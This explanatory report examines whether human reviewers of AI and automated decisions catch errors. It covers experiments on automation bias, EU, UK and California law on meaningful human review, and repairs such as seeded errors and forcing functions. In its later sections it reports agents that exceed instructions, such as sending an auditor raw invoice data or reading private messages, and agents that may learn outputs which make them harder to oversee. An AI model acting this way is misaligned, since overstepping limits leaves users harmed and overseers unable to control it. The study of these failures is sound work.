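The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals, seven of whom also joined group workshops. The interviews suggest why people might follow a recommendation even when they recognise that it is discriminatory. Many saw their job as representing their employer and would accept such a recommendation if it fitted company policy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

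Participants believed they were better than the AI at seeing how an applicant's characteristics fit together. The researchers suspect that the AI may actually be better at this, and that their simple explanations made it look cruder than it was. The interviewees were volunteers, and only four were German, so the interviews can't establish how common these views are.

The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for professionals who choose between applicants with an AI's advice. But these professionals earned more for picking strong performers, and they weren't assigned to check the AI for bias. Reviewers who were assigned to do so, and who had evidence about the AI's past decisions, might do better.

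### Child-welfare staff who resisted wrong scores

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. It also labelled the highest-risk reports as mandatory to investigate, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. The county later found that the software had miscalculated some inputs, so staff had seen wrong scores in some cases.

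De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Staff investigated 66% of all reports that the tool had labelled mandatory, but 57% of those it had labelled wrongly. They therefore overrode 34% of all the labels and 43% of the wrong ones, so they must have overridden less than 34% of the correct ones.

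That difference is fairly small, and the evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the reports whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and accepted for services more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The staff had apparently recognised serious cases that the tool had underrated.

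Staff responded to the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the reports that a correct score would have labelled mandatory, up from 58% before. Ignoring the tool completely therefore doesn't explain why they resisted its errors, and they seem to have used the score without deferring to it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the staff had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which showed the correct information even when the tool had miscalculated it. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only the characteristics the generic AI used. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the two results, though nobody has tested it by giving only one group of reviewers extra evidence.

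The study counted a score as wrong if the software had miscalculated it, but a correctly calculated score can also be a poor guide to what will happen to a child. The researchers also could not compare the staff's decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the tool automatically. Their results show that people can notice faulty scores, but not whether human review left children better off overall.

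A more recent study, *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), examines the value of human judgment in a trial of college advising, where an algorithm can identify students at risk of dropping out and advisers decide what to do. It argues that anyone evaluating such a programme must account for the advisers' expertise as well as the algorithm. But its evidence on discretion comes only from the group that received algorithm-supported advising, so it can't directly show how students would have fared if the college had followed the algorithm without advisers.

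### Results across hundreds of experiments

Individual studies have found different results, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (This is Michelle Vaccaro, not the Kristen Vaccaro who tested the random slider.) Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together.

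On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, adding the human made results 0.54 worse.

In one set of experiments with the same design and equally accurate AI, adding a person to the AI improved accuracy on one task and reduced it on another. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

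For a while it was unclear whether the average loss would persist. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising advanced AI, notes that the loss disappeared when the 2024 analysis counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies, and found the loss again:

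| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| Together, compared with humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 95% intervals for the two losses overlap widely, so the larger figure for 2026 doesn't establish that combinations have become worse. That figure also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis, because the rest came from experiments that didn't test the AI alone. Most researchers still measure whether AI helps people without testing whether adding a person improves on the AI alone.

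AI agents carried out the 2026 analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, which they called a sanity check. They included only peer-reviewed experiments, which tend to lag behind the latest models. If AI is now better than people at more of these tasks, the 2024 pattern suggests human involvement will reduce accuracy in more of them.

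Combinations of people and AI did better in the 2026 analysis when each handled different parts of a task. In most of the earlier experiments, the AI recommended a complete decision and a human made the final choice, as at the lender. This doesn't show that dividing the work caused the better results, because the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways. The averages also treat a missed error and a wrong override as equally harmful. A reviewer who makes a system slightly less accurate can still be worth having if the errors they catch are much more harmful than the ones they add.

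## What the law requires of human review

Several privacy laws place extra duties on decisions that a machine makes alone, so an organisation can avoid those duties by adding a reviewer, even if the reviewer never changes an outcome. Whether this works depends largely on what evidence a court or regulator would accept that the review was real.

### Solely automated decisions in the EU

According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a French law of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing to make decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour. The EU adopted a broader version in 1995. Since 2018 the rule has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

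Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let people give their side, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

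Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines adopted in 2017, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful rather than token. Article 22 therefore still applies if the lender's two reviewers confirm everything without reading it.

The Court of Justice of the EU extended the rule in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that uses it "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, neither company would have had to explain much, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it had not made the decision.

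In that case, the German court that made the referral had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. This is reasonable evidence that a bank depends on a score, but agreement with the score, like an approval rate, is also high when careful reviewers check an accurate system. The Court did not set a threshold, so a lender with an accurate system should keep evidence of what its reviewers did in each case, not just how often they agreed with the score.

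Dutch courts considered what that evidence might be when drivers sued Uber for deactivating their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber replied that specialist staff had investigated and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated anyone. A district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the decision in April 2023, finding that the human involvement was not much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and it had not heard the drivers' side before acting. Requiring two people to agree was therefore not enough without evidence that they were competent and had really examined the case.

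The largest penalty was for a simpler violation. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly because its systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers 2018 to 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed. No court has given a final ruling.

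People also have a stronger right to an explanation when a decision falls under Article 22. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. An organisation that considers these a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to explain. Applicants who believe a human made the decision may never ask for this explanation, even though it could reveal that the decision was automated.

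### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has now rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The new rules, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance and sets expectations*. Organisations may now let a machine make significant decisions alone if they provide the safeguards, though stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records.

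Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The ICO's draft guidance from March 2026 gives criteria for meaningful involvement, including authority, training and attention to the relevant data. The ICO says organisations *must* ensure the review happens before the decision takes effect, but only that they *should* record what the human did. A lender without records might therefore comply, but it would have little evidence to show a regulator who doubted its compliance.

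The ICO also distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision and determines whether the safeguards apply. Intervention happens afterwards, when someone asks a person to review a solely automated decision about them. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), this reviewer also needs the authority to change the decision and access to all the relevant data, and must not be a token presence.

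The other safeguards are an explanation of the particular decision, a chance to make representations and a way to contest the result. A rejected loan applicant might need to know what data the system used, what period the data covered and what risks the system identified. The organisation has a month to act on a challenge, or up to three months if the case is complex. The ICO says that if reviewers regularly change decisions after a challenge, the system may have a problem.

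The guidance is not final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, but on 13 November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The guidance will inform a planned statutory code of practice on both subjects, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

Ministers could change the test sooner by making regulations that specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. Article 22D gives them this power over ordinary organisations, and the *Data Protection Act 2018* gives them the same power over the police and other law enforcement bodies. The regulations, which need Parliament's approval, could either accept a single click or rule it out.

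The law enforcement rules also allow human review to take place after a decision has been made. A police force can skip the safeguards if, for example, they would obstruct an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This may correct a mistake, but it isn't real oversight of the original decision.

### California's three conditions

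California's privacy regulator approved rules on automated decision-making in 2025, and businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must

- know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision,
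- review and analyse that output, along with any other information relevant to the decision, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on this analysis.

The second condition rules out a reviewer who sees only a score. The California Privacy Protection Agency's replies to public comments, recorded in *FSOR Appendix B*, suggest how strictly it will apply the definition. Some commenters wanted the definition to require only that a reviewer be *equipped* to analyse the output when appropriate, without reviewing every result. The agency kept its wording but said that reviewers need not analyse "all" the information.

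Other commenters wanted the definition to require enough time and resources as well as authority. The agency replied that analysing the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. On that reading, the lender's reviewers would not meet the definition if a proper review takes 12 minutes and they have only 2.4. But the requirement appears in the agency's reply and not in the definition, so a business could try to dispute it.

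Under California's privacy law, a business that uses technology to make significant decisions without human involvement must assess the risks, tell people beforehand, and generally let them opt out and see how it used the technology. The law exempts much of the data that lenders hold under federal banking rules, so these duties may matter more in areas such as hiring.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

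The EU's AI Act regulates both how companies design AI systems and how organisations use them. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess whether people are creditworthy. Article 14 covers human oversight.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider, usually the company that makes the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses it.

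Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its human overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The evidence in the right-hand column is a suggestion and not part of the Act.

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | Evidence the lender could collect |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | Reviewers notice when a test version lowers every score by ten points |
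| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Reviewers catch seeded errors that contradict the evidence in the file |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Reviewers can explain what a score of 54 means |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Logs show overrides that took effect, and reviewers face no penalty for them |
| 4(e) | Intervene or stop the system safely | In a drill, a reviewer stops the system and no further letters go out |

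Clause 4(b) is unusual for a law because it names a psychological tendency, automation bias. But it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, not that they resist it. A training slide might therefore be enough to comply, and awareness may not change much. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals knew that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and the AI still influenced their choices.

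Paragraph 5 is the most demanding. A deployer that uses AI to identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each person catches 20% of wrong matches and rejects 2% of correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch

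1 − 0.8² = 36%

of the wrong matches and reject 1 − 0.98² = 4% of the correct ones. The gain is smaller if the same blurred photograph misleads both people, or if the second simply trusts the first.

A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article expressly requires anyone to measure how many errors those people catch. The best argument for such a duty is that paragraph 1 requires *effective* oversight, which a provider can hardly show if overseers miss nearly every mistake in realistic tests. No court has yet decided whether paragraph 1 requires this measurement.

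The AI Act's human oversight duties were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff, so organisations must still support staff in learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough.

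Delays to the technical standards were one reason for the postponement. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without one, each provider has to work out for itself what effective oversight involves. The European Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk and must publish final ones by August 2027. The guidelines may settle who has to comply with Article 14, but not how to measure how well reviewers do their job.

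### What each law would accept as proof

| Law | Legal effect of a token reviewer | Evidence that the review is real |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | None, the decision still counts as solely automated | Competent staff with authority examined the case, and the outcome did not simply follow the score |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | None, the safeguards still apply | A trained person with authority considered the relevant data before the decision took effect |
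| California's rules | None, the technology still counts as replacing a human | The reviewer could interpret the output, analysed other relevant information and could change the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None, the duties apply with or without a reviewer | The system's design lets people understand, override and stop it, and the deployer assigns competent people |

The first three laws resemble the checks an auditor would make before measuring errors, so a careful reviewer with good records could satisfy all three without catching any errors. Seeded errors would still be useful evidence in a dispute, because if reviewers caught almost none of them, it would be hard to believe that anyone had analysed the files.

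### Why a token reviewer can be the cheapest option

A token reviewer satisfies none of these laws, but three of them give organisations a reason to try one, because a review that looks real enough lets them avoid the duties that apply to automated decisions. Suppose the lender pays staff $30 an hour and rejects 300 of its 1,000 applicants each week. Suppose also that 10% of the rejected applicants would challenge the decision if they knew it was automated.

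| What the lender does | Staff time per week | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms every recommendation in 1.2 seconds, the speed reported at Cigna | 20 minutes | $10 |
| Admits that the decisions are automated and spends 45 minutes on each of 30 challenges | 22.5 hours | $675 |
| Reviews every application properly for 12 minutes | 200 hours | $6,000 |

Clicking through the list saves the lender $665 a week, or about $34,600 a year, compared with admitting that the decisions are automated. A $1 million fine would outweigh this saving only if the lender had more than a 3.5% chance of paying it each year. If the lender had to choose between a token review and a proper one, the token review would save it almost $6,000 a week.

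The lender's incentive to pretend depends heavily on how many people complain. If only 0.2% of rejected applicants challenged the decision, as with the American health insurance denials, the second option would cost about $14 a week in staff time. Although the lender would also have to pay for explanations and legal advice, it would gain little from pretending. It might gain more from being able to tell applicants that a person had confirmed the decision.

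The new British rules weaken, in one respect, the incentive to pass off automated decisions as human ones. Under the EU's Article 22, a lender that admits its decisions are automated can't lawfully continue unless one of the exceptions applies. In Britain it can usually continue if it provides the required safeguards, although people lose the protection of a general ban.

Organisations seem to avoid the label "automated decision-making". The ICO writes in the draft impact assessment for its guidance that many classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" instead. Only 1% of British businesses that handle digitised personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. In a survey of British financial firms that year, 55% of AI applications involved automated decisions, but only 2% of those were fully autonomous. These figures don't show how often organisations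 mislabel their systems, because many of the systems may have careful reviewers.

An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. Commenters warned that the later, narrower wording would likewise let companies escape the rules with a bare minimum of human involvement. Some said businesses had already avoided New York City's law on automated hiring tools this way. The agency replied that its definition sets a "performance-based standard" and that a business can't "self-certify" its way out of the rules.

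European and British regulators both look at what the reviewer does and ignore the job title. That is the right legal test, but a business decides for itself, at least at first, whether its reviewers meet it, and a rejected applicant can't see how long the reviewer spent on the file. Most of the recruiters the ICO spoke to believed they were only using decision support. For the test to work, regulators have to inspect logs or test reviewers often enough that a token review isn't worth the risk.

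### Requiring proof that review works

Ben Green's remedy for the false security of human oversight is to require government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce empirical evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. The economist Johannes Walter made a related proposal for the AI Act in a 2023 policy brief, *Human Oversight Done Right*. He wanted tests of whether human oversight prevents harm in each high-risk use, and feedback for reviewers on their past decisions. The feedback would need some care, since giving it after every case can make people more reluctant to report rare errors.

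Requiring proof first would largely remove the incentive to hire token reviewers. The lender could not treat its decisions as human ones, or count the review as a safeguard, until its reviewers had passed a realistic test, for example on old files. The British government may not need a new Act of Parliament to require this, because its power to describe cases in which human involvement is not meaningful seems wide enough to cover untested reviewers, though a court might disagree.

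A law could also require organisations to publish their reviewers' catch rates. Applicants, journalists and competitors could then question a poor figure without waiting for a regulator to investigate. Organisations would need to publish the figure with its margin of error, the false-override rate and a description of the test cases.

The cost of the test is a serious objection for small organisations. The lender might spend 80 hours finding real mistakes to copy, 60 hours preparing 60 seeded files and 24 hours having two colleagues check the right answers. At $30 an hour this comes to $4,920, or about 8% of the $62,400 a year that its reviewers cost. A lender with 50 applications a week and the same 2.4 minutes for each would spend only $3,120 a year on review. It would need just as many seeded files for an equally precise result, so the test would cost more than a year of review.

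The small lender would also have trouble hiding the test from its reviewers. Its system makes about 2.5 errors a week, so adding five seeded errors a week would triple the number they see. To avoid this, the lender would have to spread the test over years or accept a less precise result. The law could let a vendor run one test for many small customers, but reviewers who do well with ten minutes per file in a vendor's trial may do badly with two minutes at work. Exempting the smallest organisations may be more honest than relying on a vendor's test.

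Organisations could also game the figures. If the law required only a minimum catch rate, reviewers could meet it by overriding enough recommendations at random. Publishing the false-override rate would expose this. Using easy test cases would be harder to detect, because it raises the catch rate without creating false overrides, so an outside body should choose the cases or at least inspect them.

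The hardest objection is that people often disagree about what counts as an error. The lender can check whether an applicant's income was wrong in the file, but people may not agree on which of two good candidates an employer should have hired. If the law lets each organisation define its own errors, one with a discriminatory policy could report a high catch rate by counting departures from that policy as mistakes. Published rates would also be hard to compare, since a bank with subtle test cases might look worse than one with obvious ones.

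A mandatory test could begin by checking whether reviewers catch factual errors that anyone can verify from the file, such as a missing severance payment or another person's debt. It would miss bad judgment, but a reviewer who overlooks plain facts is unlikely to catch subtler problems. For decisions without an agreed answer, the law could still require an organisation to show that its reviewers read the evidence and can explain their reasons, which is roughly what the privacy laws already require.

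### Protection with or without a reviewer

Another way to remove the incentive is to give people the same basic protections whether or not a human was involved in the decision. The lender would then have to explain a rejection and let the applicant contest it, even if a reviewer had confirmed it. The lender would gain nothing by adding token reviewers, and nobody would have to decide whether a reviewer's involvement was meaningful before the applicant received these protections.

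The AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk whether a person or the software makes the final decision, and it gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on a high-risk system's output. Providers can argue that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk because it does only minor or preparatory work, but not if it profiles people, as credit scoring systems do.

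Businesses object that such rules cover too much. Some commenters on California's draft feared that the rules would cover ordinary tools such as search filters, spreadsheets and calculators, which also help people make decisions. The agency focused on technology used without human involvement because it considers that use riskier. A law could avoid most of this problem by covering only significant decisions about people and only tools that evaluate them, though borderline cases would still be disputed.

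Equal protection would also remove one reason to hire good reviewers, since they would no longer exempt an organisation from any requirements. A lender would still want someone to catch bad loans, but it would have little reason to look for wrongful rejections. The rights to an explanation and to contest a decision help those who use them, and most people don't. If lawmakers want someone to look for wrongful rejections that nobody contests, they will have to require that review separately and specify how the lender must show that it works.

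## Repairing, moving or removing a review that fails

If the lender's reviewers catch only 12 of 60 seeded errors, the lender can't keep counting the review as a safeguard. It can strengthen the review, move the reviewers to fewer, larger decisions, or replace the review with automated checks and say so. The choice should depend on why the review failed. More time will help reviewers who miss errors because they are too rushed to read the files, but not reviewers who are worse at the task than the system and have no evidence beyond what it already has.

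### More time and easier overrides

The simplest repair is to give reviewers enough time. At 12 minutes per application, the lender would need 200 hours of review a week instead of 40, which would cost an extra $4,800. If this raised the catch rate from 20% to 60% without adding false overrides, reviewers would catch 20 more errors a week, at a cost of $240 each. That is cheap for preventing a bad loan that costs $5,000, and still worthwhile for keeping a customer worth $500.

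Extra time is less certain to have this effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found no increase in how often automation bias occurred under time pressure, though it may have had too few cases to detect one. Time pressure did seem to make the bias more severe, because people under pressure moved closer to the AI's wrong answers.

Making overrides easier costs much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing an annotation task with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The lender could therefore ask for the same short note whether reviewers confirm or override.

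Making overrides easier may also lead to more bad ones. In the preregistered experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides reversed correct advice. Changing how the AI presented its advice affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. The lender therefore has to measure the false-override rate as well as the catch rate after any repair.

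### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes someone think the problem through. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve this purpose. With AI, it usually requires people to record their own decision before seeing the recommendation, or to explain why the recommendation might be wrong.

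*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three forcing designs with two simple kinds of AI explanation and with no AI. The researchers expected that people forced to think would rely less on the AI's wrong answers but would like the software less. Later work describes the same trade-off, in which the designs that best reduce overreliance are often the ones people find frustrating or cumbersome. Forcing designs can also fail, as in an experiment with 373 people, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), where three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

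A randomised trial with 70 American doctors suggests that whether doctors answer before or after consulting an AI may matter less than one would hope. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave the doctors difficult cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Some could use the AI from the start, while others wrote their own answers first. Those who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who started with the AI scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, starting with the AI was better by 8.9 percentage points.

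The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so its influence mostly helped. The trial doesn't show which order is better when the AI is wrong, which is what matters most for oversight.

Recording a judgment first has another advantage, because it shows how reviewers perform without the system. Everett and colleagues used the doctors' first answers as their baseline in just this way. It also tells the lender where to look. Suppose its reviewers, at 2.4 minutes per file and without seeing the recommendation, are wrong in 10% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. Each week they would disagree with the system in

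1,000 × (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 140

cases, which would include 45 of the system's 50 errors. A second look of 12 minutes at each would take 28 hours, far less than the 160 extra hours needed to review everything properly. If that second look gave the right answer 90% of the time, the lender would make 14 wrong decisions among the 140, plus 5 where reviewer and system were both wrong. The total of 19 is just within the board's limit of 20.

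This is close to a best case, because a confusing file is likely to mislead both the reviewer and the system. But it also replaces a search for rare errors with a choice between two answers, one of which must be wrong, and people are better at finding errors when errors are common.

### Showing what an approval will do

Some reviewers fail because the request leaves out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is inside run.

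*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies a subtler version of this problem. A user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request reveals the violation.

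The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. A quarter of the volunteers saw an ordinary request. A second group also saw the exact details of the action, and a third saw those details with the user's original instruction and a log of every earlier step. The fourth group got the same facts as the log, but arranged so that one sentence stated the combined effect of the action and the steps before it.

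| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last design's advantage over the plain log could be due to chance.

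When unsafe requests are rare, the gain also brings more needless refusals than it seems to. If these rates held for 1,000 requests of which 50 were unsafe, people given the fullest design instead of the short description would stop about 15 more unsafe actions but refuse about 55 more harmless ones. The change is worthwhile only if an unsafe action does nearly four times as much damage as a needless refusal. That will often be true when an agent can leak data, but perhaps not when it can only rename a file. People would probably also refuse a smaller share of both safe and unsafe requests if only one in 20 were unsafe.

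### Does overseeing AI wear down the overseer?

All these repairs assume that reviewers keep the skill to judge a case. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less its operators practise the task and follow what is going on, so they are least prepared to step in when they are most needed.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents and sums it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than its users can read them, and users have to judge them while doing their own work. They then fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent text. Because the agent does the work, they also lose the practice that would help them notice its mistakes.

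Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agents could learn to produce more of it. That would make the agents harder to oversee, even if no developer intended it.

Direct evidence of skill loss is limited and mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations done without AI was 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

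Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find such a loss in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before that period and 30.0% after it. With so few doctors, the trial could have missed a modest loss. Doctors who use this AI also still carry out the whole examination, whereas someone who approves an agent's finished work may stop doing the task.

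Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their worry is plausible, but much of their evidence about agents comes from users' own accounts, and nobody has followed people who review agents for years to see whether the reviewers' skills decline.

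They propose a long list of remedies, and researchers have tested some far more than others:

| Remedy | What it could mean at the lender | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment before the AI's answer | Reviewers decide before the software shows the recommendation | Several trials with mixed results |
| Action after missed seeded errors | A reviewer who misses several takes a break, changes tasks or retrains | Seeds can measure performance and keep people alert, but the paper cites no trial of this use with agents |
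| Breaks and rotation | Reviewers alternate between checking files and calling applicants | Research on older automated systems |
| Practice without the system | Each reviewer decides five files a week unaided, which takes an hour | Mostly argument by analogy |
| Tracking requests for evidence | The lender checks whether reviewers still open documents for large loans | New proposal, untested |

Unaided practice is usually compared to the way pilots must regularly fly without autopilot, an example given in *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article. An hour of practice a week takes little enough time to try before there is firm evidence. Monitoring deserves more caution. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the lender counts opened documents can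 open them without reading them.

### Fewer and larger decisions

If reviewing every case properly takes too much effort, people can review something else, such as a plan. Some agents ask their users to approve a plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Claude Code's users seem to read plans more closely than single commands. But a good plan protects them only if the agent follows it, and Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to assume it will.

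Checkpoints during the work can reduce how much has to be redone. If an agent takes 30 steps and goes wrong at step 5, a user who checks only at the end has to redo 26 steps, while one who also checks at step 10 has to redo 6. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checkpoints to minimise the total time spent checking and redoing work. In an experiment with 48 people, participants finished tasks 13.5% faster with these checkpoints than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred them. The experiment compared completion times, so it doesn't show that people miss fewer errors with checkpoints.

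Asking people less often doesn't by itself make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading their private messages, went beyond what they had asked for. One group had to decide on every action. For another, an AI model approved 8 routine actions and left the other 10 to the person, including all 7 that went too far. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

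People who reviewed every action stopped 60% of the excessive ones, and those who saw only the 10 stopped 54%. The group with rules stopped 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. They may have wanted some of these actions, since nearly everyone in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with rules, so the assignment was not fully random.

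Another way to use people sparingly is to give them only the cases where the system is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with acute breathing problems. For the diagnoses where the AI was likely to mislead them, the clinicians got 62% of treatment decisions right without AI and 50% when they saw its predictions. When the software hid those predictions and told them it was deferring to them, they got 55% right.

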